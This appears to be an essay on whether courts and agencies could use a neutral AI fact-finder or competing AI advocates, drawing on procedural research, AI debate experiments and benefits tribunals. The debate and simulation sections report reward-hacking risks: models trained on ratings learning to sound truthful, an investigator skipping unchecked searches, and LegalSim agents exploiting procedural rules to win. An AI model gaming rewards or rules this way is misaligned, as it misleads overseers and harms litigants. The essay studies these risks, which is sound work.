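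In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) also found that neither procedure is always better. They compared a court that relies on the most favourable piece of evidence from each side with one that takes the average of a neutral sample. The parties know more, but the neutral sample has no slant. Their comparison applies to a litigant who asks a chatbot the same question fifty times and files the most favourable answer. If the opponent does the same, a judge who takes the midpoint may come close to the truth. If the opponent can afford to ask only twice, the midpoint will usually lean towards the side that asked more often.

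Kim (2014), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition*, combined several of these effects. Advocates search harder than a judge would, and the judge also learns from what they don't disclose. But the adversarial procedure loses information between the advocates and the judge, and when it loses enough, the judge-led procedure is more accurate despite the weaker search. In later work on expert testimony, Kim found that litigants' behaviour can leave the court less certain and its decisions less accurate under a decentralised system than under a centralised one.

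### Who pays and who checks

A party's ability to search for evidence also depends on money. Demougin and Deffains found in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* that the adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower cost to society. But the judge-led procedure may be better overall, because the state controls what each investigation costs, whereas adversarial investigations depend mainly on what people can afford. This supports the case for a neutral AI fact-finder where one side is much poorer, provided the court pays for a proper search.

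In *Information Provision and Monitoring of the Decision Maker*, Iossa and Palumbo considered a decision-maker who may abuse his position. They found that appeals control him better when the parties supply the information than when an independent investigator does. A court that relied on an AI investigator would lose some of this protection unless the parties could also obtain their own evidence.

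### Control and the feeling of fairness

The economic models leave out whether the losing side accepts the result. John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, began to study this at the University of North Carolina in the early 1970s. In an experiment they published with two colleagues in 1974, students played a business game in which one team was accused of spying on another. Some of the accused had their own lawyer, while others relied on a single neutral lawyer who presented the evidence for both sides. Students with their own lawyer rated the procedure as fairer, whether they won or lost.

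In 1978, Allan Lind, a psychologist who worked with Thibaut and Walker, and three colleagues studied the question with students in the United States, Britain, France and West Germany. The French and German students also tended to prefer the adversarial version, so familiarity with American courts can't explain the whole result.

Thibaut and Walker explained this by distinguishing control over the decision from control over the process, meaning the choice of evidence and arguments. People will often let an outsider make the decision as long as they control what the outsider hears. At first, Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted this control because it helped them get a fair outcome.

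Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, found that this was only part of the reason. In their experiment, an experimenter set students a target for a work task. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter chose the target, others gave it only after hearing that the target was final, and the rest had no say. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change anything still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did, which suggests that people also value being heard for its own sake.

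### How hard advocates search

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) tested how the two procedures affect the search for evidence in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*. Law students prepared a case by buying facts one at a time. Some worked for one party and others for the court. The researchers also varied how many of the available facts favoured each side.

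Advocates searched harder than neutral investigators mainly when the facts they had found were bad for their client, and they then kept buying more in the hope of something better. This partly supports Dewatripont and Tirole, because the weaker side got a more determined search than a neutral person would have given it. But it also made the evidence less representative. If 30 facts in a dispute favour the plaintiff and 10 favour the defendant, a neutral searcher who picks eight at random will find about six for the plaintiff and two for the defendant. But if the plaintiff's lawyer stops at six and the defendant's lawyer keeps searching until he also has six, the case will look even.

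The extra search is still valuable if one of those additional facts is decisive, such as an alibi. It does more harm if the judge only compares how much evidence each side has produced. The experiment measured how students searched for facts of roughly equal importance, so it doesn't show how often real cases depend on one hard-to-find document.

Block, Parker and Dusek (1998), in *Fact-Finding in the Legal Procedure*, studied whether a court discovers facts that one party wants to hide. In a fuller version, published in 2000 with Olga Vyborna, questioning by the judge worked better when only the party hiding a fact knew about it, but questioning by the parties worked better when the opponent had some hint of it and so knew what to ask. Without a hint, the opponent had no advantage over the judge.

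This suggests asking the parties for leads even if a neutral AI does the searching. For example, a dismissed worker may know that a manager kept a private notebook, which an AI investigator would never learn from the company's official files.

### Doubts about the experiments

Mirjan Damaška, a scholar of comparative procedure, objected in 1975 that the "nonadversary" arrangement in the experiment on searching was a poor copy of continental practice. In the experiment, a student collected the facts and passed them to somebody else, whereas a continental judge both asks the questions and decides the case. This difference is a serious problem for comparing American and German courts, but it matters less for AI, because a neutral system that gathers evidence for a human judge would work much like the student.

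Hayden and Anderson (1979), in a critique of Thibaut and Walker's methods, doubted that such laboratory results could justify recommendations for real courts. Students in a game risk very little, meet their lawyer only briefly, and don't pay for the procedure they prefer, although cost is one of the main reasons for wanting a neutral fact-finder. Nobody in these studies was questioned by a machine, so the results can't show whether people would feel heard by an AI investigator.

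Even so, later work has found the same contrast between fairness and accuracy. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* reports that people often see adversarial procedure as fairer, while researchers associate judge-led procedure more strongly with finding the truth, although both depend heavily on local rules. *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* (Sevier, 2014) found a similar split in public views of the two systems.

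The same feature of a procedure can affect the two measures differently. A defendant whose lawyer finds four more helpful facts will feel well served, even if those facts make a weak case look stronger than it is. A litigant may also find a hearing fair because she told her story in full, even if it didn't affect the decision. A neutral investigator, by contrast, might reach the right answer from a database in seconds and leave both parties feeling that nobody had listened to them.

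Thibaut and Walker came to accept that the best procedure depends on its aim. In *A Theory of Procedure* (1978), they argued that a neutral third party should control both the evidence and the decision when the aim is to find the truth, but that the parties should control the evidence when the aim is to divide something fairly between people with competing interests. Many lawsuits raise both kinds of question. A court dividing a family's property could ask a neutral expert what the house is worth, but the former spouses would still want to explain for themselves why one of them should keep it.

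## One AI fact-finder or competing AI advocates: what tests show

Computer scientists have compared single AI systems with opposing ones for several years, mostly without courts in mind. They wanted to know how people can check the answers of a more knowledgeable machine. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Tests since then suggest that an opponent helps most when a lone adviser could hide the evidence. When every system has the same evidence, the benefit is smaller and less reliable.

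### Debate against a single adviser

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, researchers at New York University asked people to act as judges and choose between two answers to hard questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. In debates, two people who had read the story each defended one answer and could show the judge short quotations from the story. In the other sessions, the judge could question only one adviser, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84 percent of the debates and 74 percent of the sessions with one adviser, and the debates were about a third shorter.

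In about half of the mistakes judges made with a single adviser, the adviser was defending the wrong answer and the judge failed to get the key evidence from them. In a debate, the opponent could quote that evidence.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage disappeared. Judges were right 78 percent of the time after a debate and 80 percent with one adviser. GPT-4 was bad at arguing convincingly for false answers, and it often repeated quotations. It is now several generations old, so this result is a weak guide to current systems.

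The bigger problem for a court is that the experiment didn't include a neutral fact-finder. It compared two advocates with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time, like a party's lawyer with no opponent. The experiment therefore supports having two advocates instead of one such adviser.

### Training an AI to be neutral

The New York researchers object that a developer must first train a neutral AI magistrate to seek the truth. That may be difficult because developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers. If the raters can't tell a true answer from a false one that sounds just as good, the model learns to sound truthful. A court's instruction to be impartial may not undo this training.

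An advocate is easier to reward than a fact-finder because the developer only has to record who won. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so that training a system to win also trains it to be honest.

This objection is strongest against an AI investigator. If the system never asks a clinic for the two missing months of records, a rater who sees only its report has no reason to mark it down. The objection is weaker for tasks whose answers the developer can check, such as whether a set of accounts adds up. There the developer can reward accuracy directly, although the system might be less careful with questions that nobody can check.

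Debate also needs a judge who is trying to find the truth. In court that would normally be a human, but someone would have to train an AI judge to be neutral too. The researchers proposed debate mainly as a way to train models. A developer could train a model through debate, and a court could then use it alone as a neutral fact-finder.

### Advisers who choose their own answer

Later results depend a good deal on what the judge can see. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, report that in 2024 Khan and colleagues found gains from debate when the judge couldn't see the source text. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found little or no gain when a weaker AI judge had all the information. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

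Elasky and colleagues gave the lone adviser a fairer test by letting it choose which answer to defend. In one version, the adviser solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution. In the other, a critic also examined the solution and could agree or disagree. In both, a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points with three of the five pairs of models and made no difference with the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked its points instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added very little.

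This critic had no side to defend, so it resembled an independent reviewer more than a partisan AI advocate. The result suggests that a court might get much of the benefit of an opposing advocate by having a second neutral system check the first one's findings. However, a computer could verify the answers to these problems, which isn't true of most disputed facts in court.

Human judges may gain more from hearing both sides than AI judges do. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, about which many already had firm views. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after an AI debate, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after consulting a single AI adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also found that debate helped people revise mistaken beliefs. Weaker AI judges did not improve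 comparably in most settings and sometimes became less accurate.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested having two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of debating. Compared with debate, this improved the results of the weakest AI judges by 6.3 percent on average, but stronger judges did about 3 percent better with debate.

### The same evidence at a similar cost

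A multi-role system might do better than a single judge simply because it uses more computation. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, using 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined, such as the claim that tourism makes up 24 percent of Kenya's GDP.

For each claim, every system received the same packet, usually eight short passages. Some passages contained the fact-checkers' own findings, and the rest came from other claims. No system could search for more evidence. The possible verdicts were that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting, or was not enough to decide.

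The simplest system was a single AI judge that read the packet and gave a verdict. The most elaborate was a "Tribunal", which worked as follows:

1. An advocate proposed findings for or against the claim, each with a quotation from the packet.
2. A challenger, which didn't see the advocate's work, looked for counter-evidence and missing qualifications.
3. A computer program checked that every quotation really appeared in the packet.
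4. An auditor stated what each quotation established, without knowing who had offered it or for which side.
5. The program accepted a finding only if the auditor's reading matched the proposer's, and worked out the verdict from the accepted findings. If it accepted none, the Tribunal abstained.

The researchers hid the side from the auditor because earlier work had found that a judging model gives scores closer to one it has already seen, even when told to ignore it.

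The table gives the main results. Model sizes, 9B and 27B, are in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Cost is measured in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes.

| System | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One 9B judge | 186 | 3,754 |
| One 27B judge | 156 | 3,824 |
| 9B judge asked five times, majority vote | 196 | 18,678 |
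| Tribunal alone, six combinations of models | 153–164 | about 16,500–17,900 |
| 9B judge corrected by the 9B Tribunal | 195 | about 21,000 |

The larger judge did worse because it more often declined to decide. One claim was that two named men had gone to prison for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. A passage in the packet confirmed the crime and the sentences but didn't name the men. The 9B judge accepted the claim, as the fact-checkers had, while the 27B judge found the information insufficient. A criminal court might well prefer that caution. The researchers had also developed their instructions with the 9B model, which may have given that model an advantage.

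Abstention hurt the Tribunal too. With the 9B model in every role, it reached no verdict on 132 claims, and the single judge had been right on 63 of those. When the Tribunal reached a verdict, it was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the judge. The program's rules caused some of the abstentions. In the Kenya case, three passages put tourism's share at between 8 and 11 percent, and the auditor agreed that they refuted the claim. The program still rejected the finding because the auditor had tied the comparison to particular years and the claim didn't mention any.

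In the last row of the table, whenever the Tribunal issued a certificate, meaning that it reached a verdict, that verdict replaced the judge's. This corrected 16 of the judge's mistakes but overturned 7 correct verdicts, for a net gain of 9. Asking the judge five times produced almost the same gain at a similar cost. Both gains are small, given that reordering the passages changed whether the answer was right on about 8 percent of claims.

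The Tribunal's verdict depended mostly on which model was the auditor and hardly at all on which were the advocate and challenger. In practice, the auditor was a second judge that read one quotation at a time. The advocate could offer findings for either side and received no reward for winning. The experiment is therefore better evidence about dividing a neutral inquiry among models than about letting each party bring its own advocate.

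A court might still prefer the Tribunal to a vote because it produces a list of quotations that the parties can challenge. But a finding can be bad even when the quotation cited for it is genuine. In a further test, the researchers removed the fact-checkers' findings and left only passages about other claims. The 9B judge still decided 43 of the 300 claims, and the 9B Tribunal decided 38. The Tribunal rejected a claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals because an unrelated passage mentioned a prank website called React 365.

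A single AI judge can also list the evidence on both sides and then disregard one side. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined claims on which the AI judge picked a side even though the evidence conflicted. GPT-5.6 Terra had itself listed evidence against its verdict in 18 of 27 such cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 had done so in 23 of 33. If a court published the list with the verdict, the losing party could at least point out the mismatch.

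### Simulated trials

Tests with legal cases are less tightly controlled, and one supports using opposing roles. *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the model DeepSeek-v3 on 200 Chinese criminal cases, with and without a simulated trial in which copies of the model played the judge, prosecutor, defence lawyer, defendant and stenographer. The trial raised the model's accuracy from 50.5 to 73 percent in predicting whether the real court had granted probation, and from 68 to 83.5 percent in predicting whether it had imposed a fine. The trial made almost no difference to how often the predicted prison term fell within the right legal range.

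The researchers took the evidence from the real court's written decision, so the agents didn't have to gather any. The test also measured agreement with the real sentence, not whether the defendant had done what the prosecution alleged. Part of the gain may come from the extra computing, since a full trial uses much more of it than a direct answer. Two simpler court simulations using the same model didn't consistently beat the model on its own. The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) describes another system that predicted judgments more accurately after its agents discussed the case and reached a consensus, so the agents may not need to oppose one another.

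AI judges have also had trouble conducting hearings. *Ready Jurist One* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 AI agents in simulated consultations, drafting tasks and trials. As a judge, DeepSeek-v3 scored 24 out of 100 for completing the required stages of a civil trial and 42 for a criminal one. The researchers attribute the low scores more to poor handling of procedure and of the other participants than to ignorance of the law. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

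In most of these simulations, the agents gain nothing by winning. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) instead rewarded AI litigants for winning, raising the other side's costs, using up time and extracting settlements from weak claims. The agents found chains of procedural moves that exploited the rules. Because the simulation rewarded this behaviour, the result shows that it is possible but not how common it would be. Such exploitation is still a drawback of partisan agents that a fact-checking test can't detect.

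### A trial that would settle more

Courts seldom receive eight short passages that include the answer. Somebody first has to find the evidence, which may include hundreds of pages and a witness's uncertain memory, and the parties care who wins. An experiment that reproduced these conditions would be more useful.

Researchers could invent disputes, such as whether the seller of a house knew that the roof leaked. They would write the true story first, then spread the evidence across documents and witnesses. A roofer's invoice might be in the seller's email, and a neighbour might remember seeing buckets in the attic. Because they wrote the story, the researchers would know the right answer, which is rarely possible with real cases. Some disputes should contain no decisive evidence, to test whether the system reports that the evidence is inconclusive.

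The simulated witnesses should not volunteer some facts, so that a fact-finder does better if it knows what to ask. *LexPilot* (2026), a test of AI legal advice, uses simulated clients who behave this way. They can answer a direct question about a withheld fact or an everyday question that points to it, but they rarely reveal it when the adviser only mentions the general legal topic. For the hearing itself, researchers could adapt the framework in *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), which takes AI agents through a Chinese civil trial stage by stage.

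The experiment would run every dispute in four ways, with the same model and the same total amount of computing:

- One neutral investigator uses the whole budget.
- Two partisan agents get half each and earn a reward only if their side wins.
- A neutral investigator shares the budget with an independent critic.
- Several neutral investigators work separately and pool what they find.

The comparison includes pooled investigators because the vote of five did as well as the Tribunal's corrections. A human judge would decide each dispute from what the agents submitted, and no judge would see the same dispute twice. AI judges would be cheaper, but they may respond to debate differently from people.

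The researchers would record how often the judge was right, how often the decisive evidence emerged, and which party the mistakes hurt. They could then repeat the experiment, giving one partisan agent ten times as much computing as the other, to see how much a richer party gains. A further round could allow forged documents, which matter greatly in the economic models.

The experiment would have to be large. With 300 claims, Pavlíček and colleagues couldn't reliably detect differences smaller than about five to eight points. If the results varied as much as in their comparison of the judge with the Tribunal, detecting a three-point difference would take about 2,000 disputes.

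The experiment should also vary what the neutral investigator learns from the parties. A partisan agent can ask its client where to look, and this may be its main advantage. If a neutral investigator did just as well after asking both parties for leads, a court could keep a single investigator and require it to ask. If the partisan agents still found more, the more likely explanation would be that they had the goal of winning, and the court would have a stronger reason to let each side do its own search.

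## Choosing the cases: benefits hearings, inquests and tribunals in common-law countries

Common-law countries have long used neutral officials to find facts in some cases. When someone claims a disability benefit or dies in unexplained circumstances, an official gathers the evidence instead of waiting for two lawyers to present it. In most of these cases, either one side is too weak to build a case or nobody is on trial. These are the easiest cases in which to try a neutral AI fact-finder, because it would help officials with a job they already do.

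### A disability hearing in the United States

Americans who can't work because of illness or injury can claim disability benefits from the Social Security Administration. If the agency refuses, they can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who also works for the agency. Nobody appears for the agency to oppose the claim. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Sims v. Apfel* (2000), Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the judge must investigate the facts and develop the arguments both for and against paying the benefit. Only three other justices joined this part of his opinion, but the practice was already decades old.

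The U.S. Supreme Court's *Richardson v. Perales* (1971) describes one such claim in detail. Pedro Perales, a truck driver in San Antonio, said he had hurt his back lifting an object at work in 1965. The inquiry went as follows:

1. A state agency, which makes the first decision, obtained his hospital records and a report from his own doctor, Max Morales.
2. The agency paid an orthopaedic surgeon to examine Perales. The surgeon thought he was exaggerating, and the agency refused the claim.
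3. Perales asked for a second look, and Morales wrote that he was totally and permanently disabled. The agency sent Perales to a psychiatrist and then refused again.
4. Perales asked for a hearing. The agency arranged electrical tests of his muscles and told him he could read the file and bring witnesses and a lawyer.
5. Over two hearings, the examiner (the official now called an administrative law judge) heard Perales, Morales, a former colleague and an expert on jobs. He also called a medical adviser who hadn't examined Perales but could explain the other doctors' reports. Perales's lawyer cross-examined the adviser.
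6. The examiner found that the injury was mild and that Perales could work as a watchman or ticket-taker, among other jobs.

Perales objected that most of the doctors whose reports counted against him never testified. The Supreme Court allowed the written reports because Perales could have asked the agency to summon the doctors and hadn't done so. Justice William Douglas disagreed because he thought cross-examining the doctors was essential in injury cases.

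Perales also argued that an official who gathers the evidence will naturally favor it when deciding the case. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the examiner isn't the government's lawyer, and that examiners reversed 44.2 percent of the state agencies' refusals at hearings. That rate shows that examiners didn't simply approve the agencies' decisions, but not that they reversed the right refusals or that a different examiner would have given Perales the same answer. Social Security judges vary widely in how often they award benefits, and an average doesn't show that variation.

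### When the judge misses something

A neutral fact-finder with too many cases may not investigate each one thoroughly. In *Kane v. Heckler*, a federal appeals court mentioned 150,000 hearings and just over 625 judges, or about 240 hearings per judge. The court said that a judge must develop the facts "fully and fairly", and that a judge who doesn't will know too little to make an informed decision. A claimant can therefore challenge a refusal of benefits by arguing that the judge failed to gather evidence, which suggests that gathering it isn't only the claimant's job.

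Juatassa Sims, who had joint disease and carpal tunnel syndrome, made this kind of challenge. She argued that the judge had used her records selectively, left several of her ailments out of his questions to a jobs expert, and should have ordered another medical examination. An appeals court refused to consider the last two points because she hadn't raised them when she asked the agency's Appeals Council to review the decision. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. The Council's form had only three lines for the reasons, and the agency estimated that it would take ten minutes to read and complete.

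The same reasoning should apply to an AI investigator. If a court makes the system responsible for finding the issues, a claimant shouldn't lose the right to complain about a gap because she didn't notice it at the time. American law had not fully settled this even for human judges. *Why Carr v. Saul Should Signal the End of Common Law Issue* explains that the *Sims* decision left open whether claimants must raise their points at the hearing itself.

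### Searching on a veteran's behalf

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has more detailed rules for finding evidence. *Public Law 106–475* (2000) requires the VA to make reasonable efforts to help veterans obtain the evidence for their claims. The Congressional Research Service's *Veterans' Benefits* calls this a "unique obligation".

Suppose a veteran says that a parachute landing damaged her knee. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Department of Veterans Affairs assistance in developing claims*, the VA first tells her what evidence she needs and which parts it will try to get. She names the clinic that treated her, gives rough dates and signs a release. If the clinic doesn't answer the first request, the VA normally has to ask at least once more. For military and other federal records, it must keep asking until it concludes that they don't exist or that asking again would be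 futile.

The VA must also arrange a medical examination or opinion if the file doesn't contain enough medical evidence to decide the claim. It has to do this only if there is some evidence that she has a knee problem now, that something happened during her service, and that the two may be connected. If the VA can't find a record, it has to tell her which one and what it did to look for it.

Software could follow much of this procedure, including sending the second request on time, keeping a log and writing the notice about missing records. Deciding when to stop is harder. The VA may end its help when there is "no reasonable possibility" that more evidence would support the claim, and a system trained mostly on common injuries might stop too soon on an unusual one.

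If the VA didn't make a reasonable effort to find evidence, that is a duty-to-assist error under its guidance, and a reviewer who finds one can return the claim for another decision. However, the VA won't gather new evidence for a veteran who appeals to its Board. Its duty is also less neutral than that of a Social Security judge, since it helps veterans prove their claims and has no matching duty to look for reasons to refuse them.

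### Benefits tribunals in the United Kingdom

In the United Kingdom, people who disagree with a benefits decision can appeal to a tribunal, a specialised court with simpler procedures. *Inquisitorial interventions* (Bano, 2011) traces the use of the word "inquisitorial" for these tribunals to a 1958 case about a coal miner named Hubble, who had a slipped disc and appealed because he thought his 5 percent disability rating was too low. The minister didn't dispute the 5 percent, but the tribunal took away the whole award because it blamed his disability on a condition he already had. A court upheld the tribunal's decision, reasoning that a benefit claim is more like an inquest than a lawsuit.

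Neutral inquiry can therefore hurt the person it is meant to help. An AI investigator that checked every part of every claim might hurt claimants more often. A tribunal could reduce this risk by warning claimants when the investigation might cost them an award nobody has challenged, and letting them withdraw the appeal.

The inquisitorial approach helped the claimant in *Kerr v Department for Social Development*, which the House of Lords decided in 2004. Thomas Kerr, who lived on a low income in Northern Ireland, accepted responsibility for the funeral of his brother Hugh and claimed the cost from the state. Under the rules, he could lose the payment if another brother or sister had been equally close to Hugh and wasn't receiving certain benefits. The family had been estranged for more than 20 years, and Thomas didn't know whether his brother Billy and sister Jean received any of those benefits.

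The government department could have found this out from its own records with only a name and date of birth, but it never asked Thomas for the dates. The first tribunal still ruled against him because it thought he had to prove that he met every condition.

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled for Thomas. Lady Hale described a "co-operative process of investigation" in which the department asks the right questions and the claimant answers as well as he can. If a fact is still missing, the tribunal should usually decide that point against the party that didn't do enough to find it. If both did all they could, the claimant loses when the fact was needed to show that he met a condition of the benefit, and the department loses when it was needed to show that an exception applied.

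The economic models suggested that a judge can learn from a party's silence when that party should have had proof. Under Lady Hale's rule, the judge must also consider whether anyone asked for it. To apply the rule, a court would have to check the AI investigator's log to see what it asked. Otherwise a claimant could lose because the system never asked for the one detail needed to find the record.

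UK tribunals don't all investigate to the same extent. Bano, who was president of the tribunal chamber for war pensions, found no clear agreement on how far the duty to investigate goes, and stressed that in both *Hubble* and *Kerr* the duty came from the benefits legislation. Sir Andrew Leggatt, who led a government review in 2001, wanted tribunals to help people present their own cases and to look out for points those people had missed, without appearing to take sides. He rejected both traditional adversarial procedure and a fully inquisitorial model.

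### Inquests

An inquest is a public inquiry into a death. Under the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, coroners in England and Wales must investigate if they suspect that a death was violent or unnatural, if they don't know its cause, or if the person died in state detention. The inquest establishes who died, and how, when and where. Under section 10, the coroner or jury may not frame the answers so that they appear to decide civil liability or a named person's criminal liability. If a patient dies after receiving ten times the right dose of a drug, the coroner can find that the overdose killed him but can't declare the hospital negligent.

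St John's Chambers' *Coroners’ inquests defining the inquisition* (2018) contrasts inquests with civil courts, where the parties largely control the issues and the evidence. At an inquest, the coroner decides how far the inquiry goes. According to the Chief Coroner's *The Inquest Hearing*, the coroner starts by explaining the four questions and telling everyone that nobody is on trial. The coroner questions each witness first, then the family and other "interested persons", such as a hospital, ask their questions, and the witness's own lawyer goes last. Before reaching a conclusion, the coroner asks whether anyone thinks there is more evidence to consider. The lawyers may address the coroner on the law but not on the facts.

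Interested persons can still influence the inquiry. Hill Dickinson's *Interested Persons and the 2025 Chief Coroner's Guidance for Coroners* explains that they can see the relevant evidence and comment on which witnesses the coroner should call. They don't have to challenge every statement they dispute. Guildhall Chambers' *Inquests tips for practitioners* (2025) warns lawyers that over-enthusiastic questioning has often brought out damaging evidence by accident.

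JUSTICE's *When Things Go Wrong* notes that a civil court may admit an inquest's findings, so a hospital that expects the patient's family to sue has a reason to steer the inquest, even though the hospital isn't on trial. A neutral AI fact-finder would face the same pressure if it relied on the hospital for its documents.

An AI system could put medical records in order, list gaps and draft questions for witnesses, but the coroner would still have to reach the conclusion. The Chief Coroner warns that a coroner who signs a blank form for an officer to complete is acting unlawfully, because only coroners can carry out judicial functions. The objection would be at least as strong if software completed the form.

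### What representatives still add

Claimants with a representative win more often than those without one, though representation should make little difference if neutral judges find everything that matters. According to Hansard (1987), the record of the UK Parliament, claimants won 47.8 percent of the social security appeals in 1986 at which a representative appeared, and 18.9 percent of the others. Much of this gap comes from claimants who neither attended nor sent anyone. Claimants who attended alone won 32 percent of their appeals, which means that those absent and unrepresented won only about 9 percent. It is fairer to compare represented claimants with those who attended alone, 47.8 percent against 32 percent.

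Representatives may also choose stronger cases. Hazel Genn and Yvette Genn tried to account for this in a 1989 study for the Lord Chancellor's Department, which ran the courts. They combined interviews and observations of hearings with a statistical analysis that controlled for other differences between cases. *Representation at Tribunals*, a review of the study, called it "virtually unassailable" that representation independently affects success.

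The Genns also concluded that representation makes tribunals' decisions more accurate, but the Lord Chancellor told Parliament that his department had not found significant evidence of inaccurate decisions (Hansard (1993)). A higher success rate could mean that representatives rescue good claims or that they persuade tribunals to accept weak ones. To tell the difference, researchers would need an independent way to establish who was entitled to the benefit.

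More recent figures show a similar gap. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) reports that claimants won 47 percent of all social security appeals in 2012–13 but 63 percent of those with a representative. Law Centre NI's *Social security appeal statistics 2025 26* gives a success rate of 58.2 percent for all oral hearings in Northern Ireland in the year to March 2026. With a representative, the rate was 72.3 percent for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, and 61.4 percent for Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. None of these figures is adjusted for the strength of the cases.

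The gap is a reason to doubt that a neutral system can replace an adviser. Tribunals are supposed to look for points that claimants miss, but if the Genns are right, tribunals miss some of them too. Whether an AI system could do better depends on what representatives contribute.

The Low Commission, an inquiry into legal advice in Britain, asked advisers what most improved a claimant's chances. JUSTICE reports that supporting evidence from a health or social care professional came first. Having an adviser at the hearing also scored highly, at 67 percent, but having a lawyer scored only 17 percent. These are advisers' opinions about their own work, but they fit the way benefits law operates, since a letter confirming that a claimant has arthritis is much less useful than one explaining how far she can walk before the pain stops her.

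An AI investigator could ask every claimant's doctor for that second kind of letter. It couldn't replace an adviser who notices that a proud client is playing down her pain, or who tells a client like Hubble in private that he might lose his existing award if he appeals. A neutral system would have to pass what it learned to the tribunal, so claimants could not safely ask it about that risk.

A tribunal could test how much of the gap comes from missing evidence. It could have an AI investigator gather records for a random half of the claimants without representatives, then compare their results with those of the other half. If the extra evidence raised their success rate almost to that of similar claimants with representatives, better searching would be a cheap way to help people who can't find an adviser. If it made little difference, the money would be better spent on human advisers. Independent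 experts should also review a sample of the decisions to check whether they had become more accurate, not just more favourable to claimants.

### Software in benefits agencies

Benefits agencies have used AI for narrower jobs than this. In the late 2010s the Social Security Administration introduced Insight, a program that reads disability decisions and flags possible mistakes. For example, it can flag a decision in which the judge finds that a claimant can't stand for long and then names a job that requires standing all day. But it doesn't look for a hospital record that nobody requested.

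The VA came closer to an AI investigator in 2021, when it began testing software that gathers existing medical evidence for high blood pressure claims. Staff still decide the claims, whereas Michigan let an automated system issue accusations of unemployment fraud.

The VA could test whether software of this kind finds the right evidence by running it on old claims that reviewers returned because of a poor search, since the reviewers have already identified what was missing. Faster decisions would not show that the software finds the right evidence.

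### Where to start

A court or agency choosing a first use for a neutral AI fact-finder should look for a narrow question, because it is easier to tell when the search is complete. Official records help because it is clear who holds them and others can repeat the search. Unrepresented parties have the most to gain but are also the least likely to notice a mistake, so it is important that the whole case, including the facts, can be reheard on appeal. The table applies these criteria to three kinds of case.

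| Criterion | Disability claim | Inquest | Contested commercial fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow question | Fairly narrow: can this person work? | Yes: who died, and how, when and where? | No: who knew what, and what did they intend? |
| Official records | Many medical and benefits records | Often, but a suspected body may hold them | Few; mostly private emails and accounts |
| Unrepresented party | Often the claimant | Sometimes the family | Rarely |
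| Full rehearing on appeal | Yes, after the agency's first decisions | No routine appeal | Usually not |

Disability claims are the best place to start, provided the AI does its work before the hearing. After the hearing, an American federal court considers only whether substantial evidence supports the decision, so a gap in the record may go uncorrected. The system should also begin with missing records and leave disputes about honesty to people. Another records request would not have settled the dispute in the Perales case, where five specialists' reports went against the claimant but his own doctor, who had seen him more than 30 times, was convinced that he wasn't pretending.

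Inquests are less suitable because, as Skinner notes in *The end of the road?*, the conclusion is generally the end of the matter. Since 2022 coroners have been able to hold some inquests in writing, if no interested person reasonably asks for a hearing and there is no real prospect of disagreement. An AI system could prepare the files for these. A death in a police cell would be a poor choice, because the police would hold many of the records and the state has a duty to investigate independently.

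Of the three cases, a contested commercial fraud is the least suited to a neutral fact-finder. Both sides can usually pay for their own search, and the decisive evidence may be a private message that only an insider would know to ask for. A court could still give a neutral system one narrow task, such as tracing a payment through a set of bank accounts, and leave the question of who meant to deceive whom to the trial.

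## Setting the limits of the inquiry: what the parties control

Even when an AI investigator has a narrow task, such as tracing one payment, the court has to decide what the system may look for, where it may look, and what happens if it finds something nobody asked about. In ordinary civil cases in Germany and France, two principles already settle much of this. Under the disposition principle, the parties start, define and end the case, and the court may not award more than the plaintiff claims. Under the production principle, the parties supply the facts on which the judgment rests. An AI investigator could easily make the production principle meaningless, though it would rarely need to break the disposition principle.

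### Who defines the claim and supplies the facts

Section 308 of the *German Code of Civil Procedure*, in the government's English translation on Gesetze im Internet, is headed "Binding effect of the parties' petitions". If a builder sues for €10,000 and the evidence shows that the customer owes €14,000, the court can award at most €10,000, and it can't replace the claim with something else. Schmidt's German lecture slides, *Verfahrensgrundsätze*, give the example of a debtor who admits the debt but can't pay at the moment. The judge may not simply order payment in instalments.

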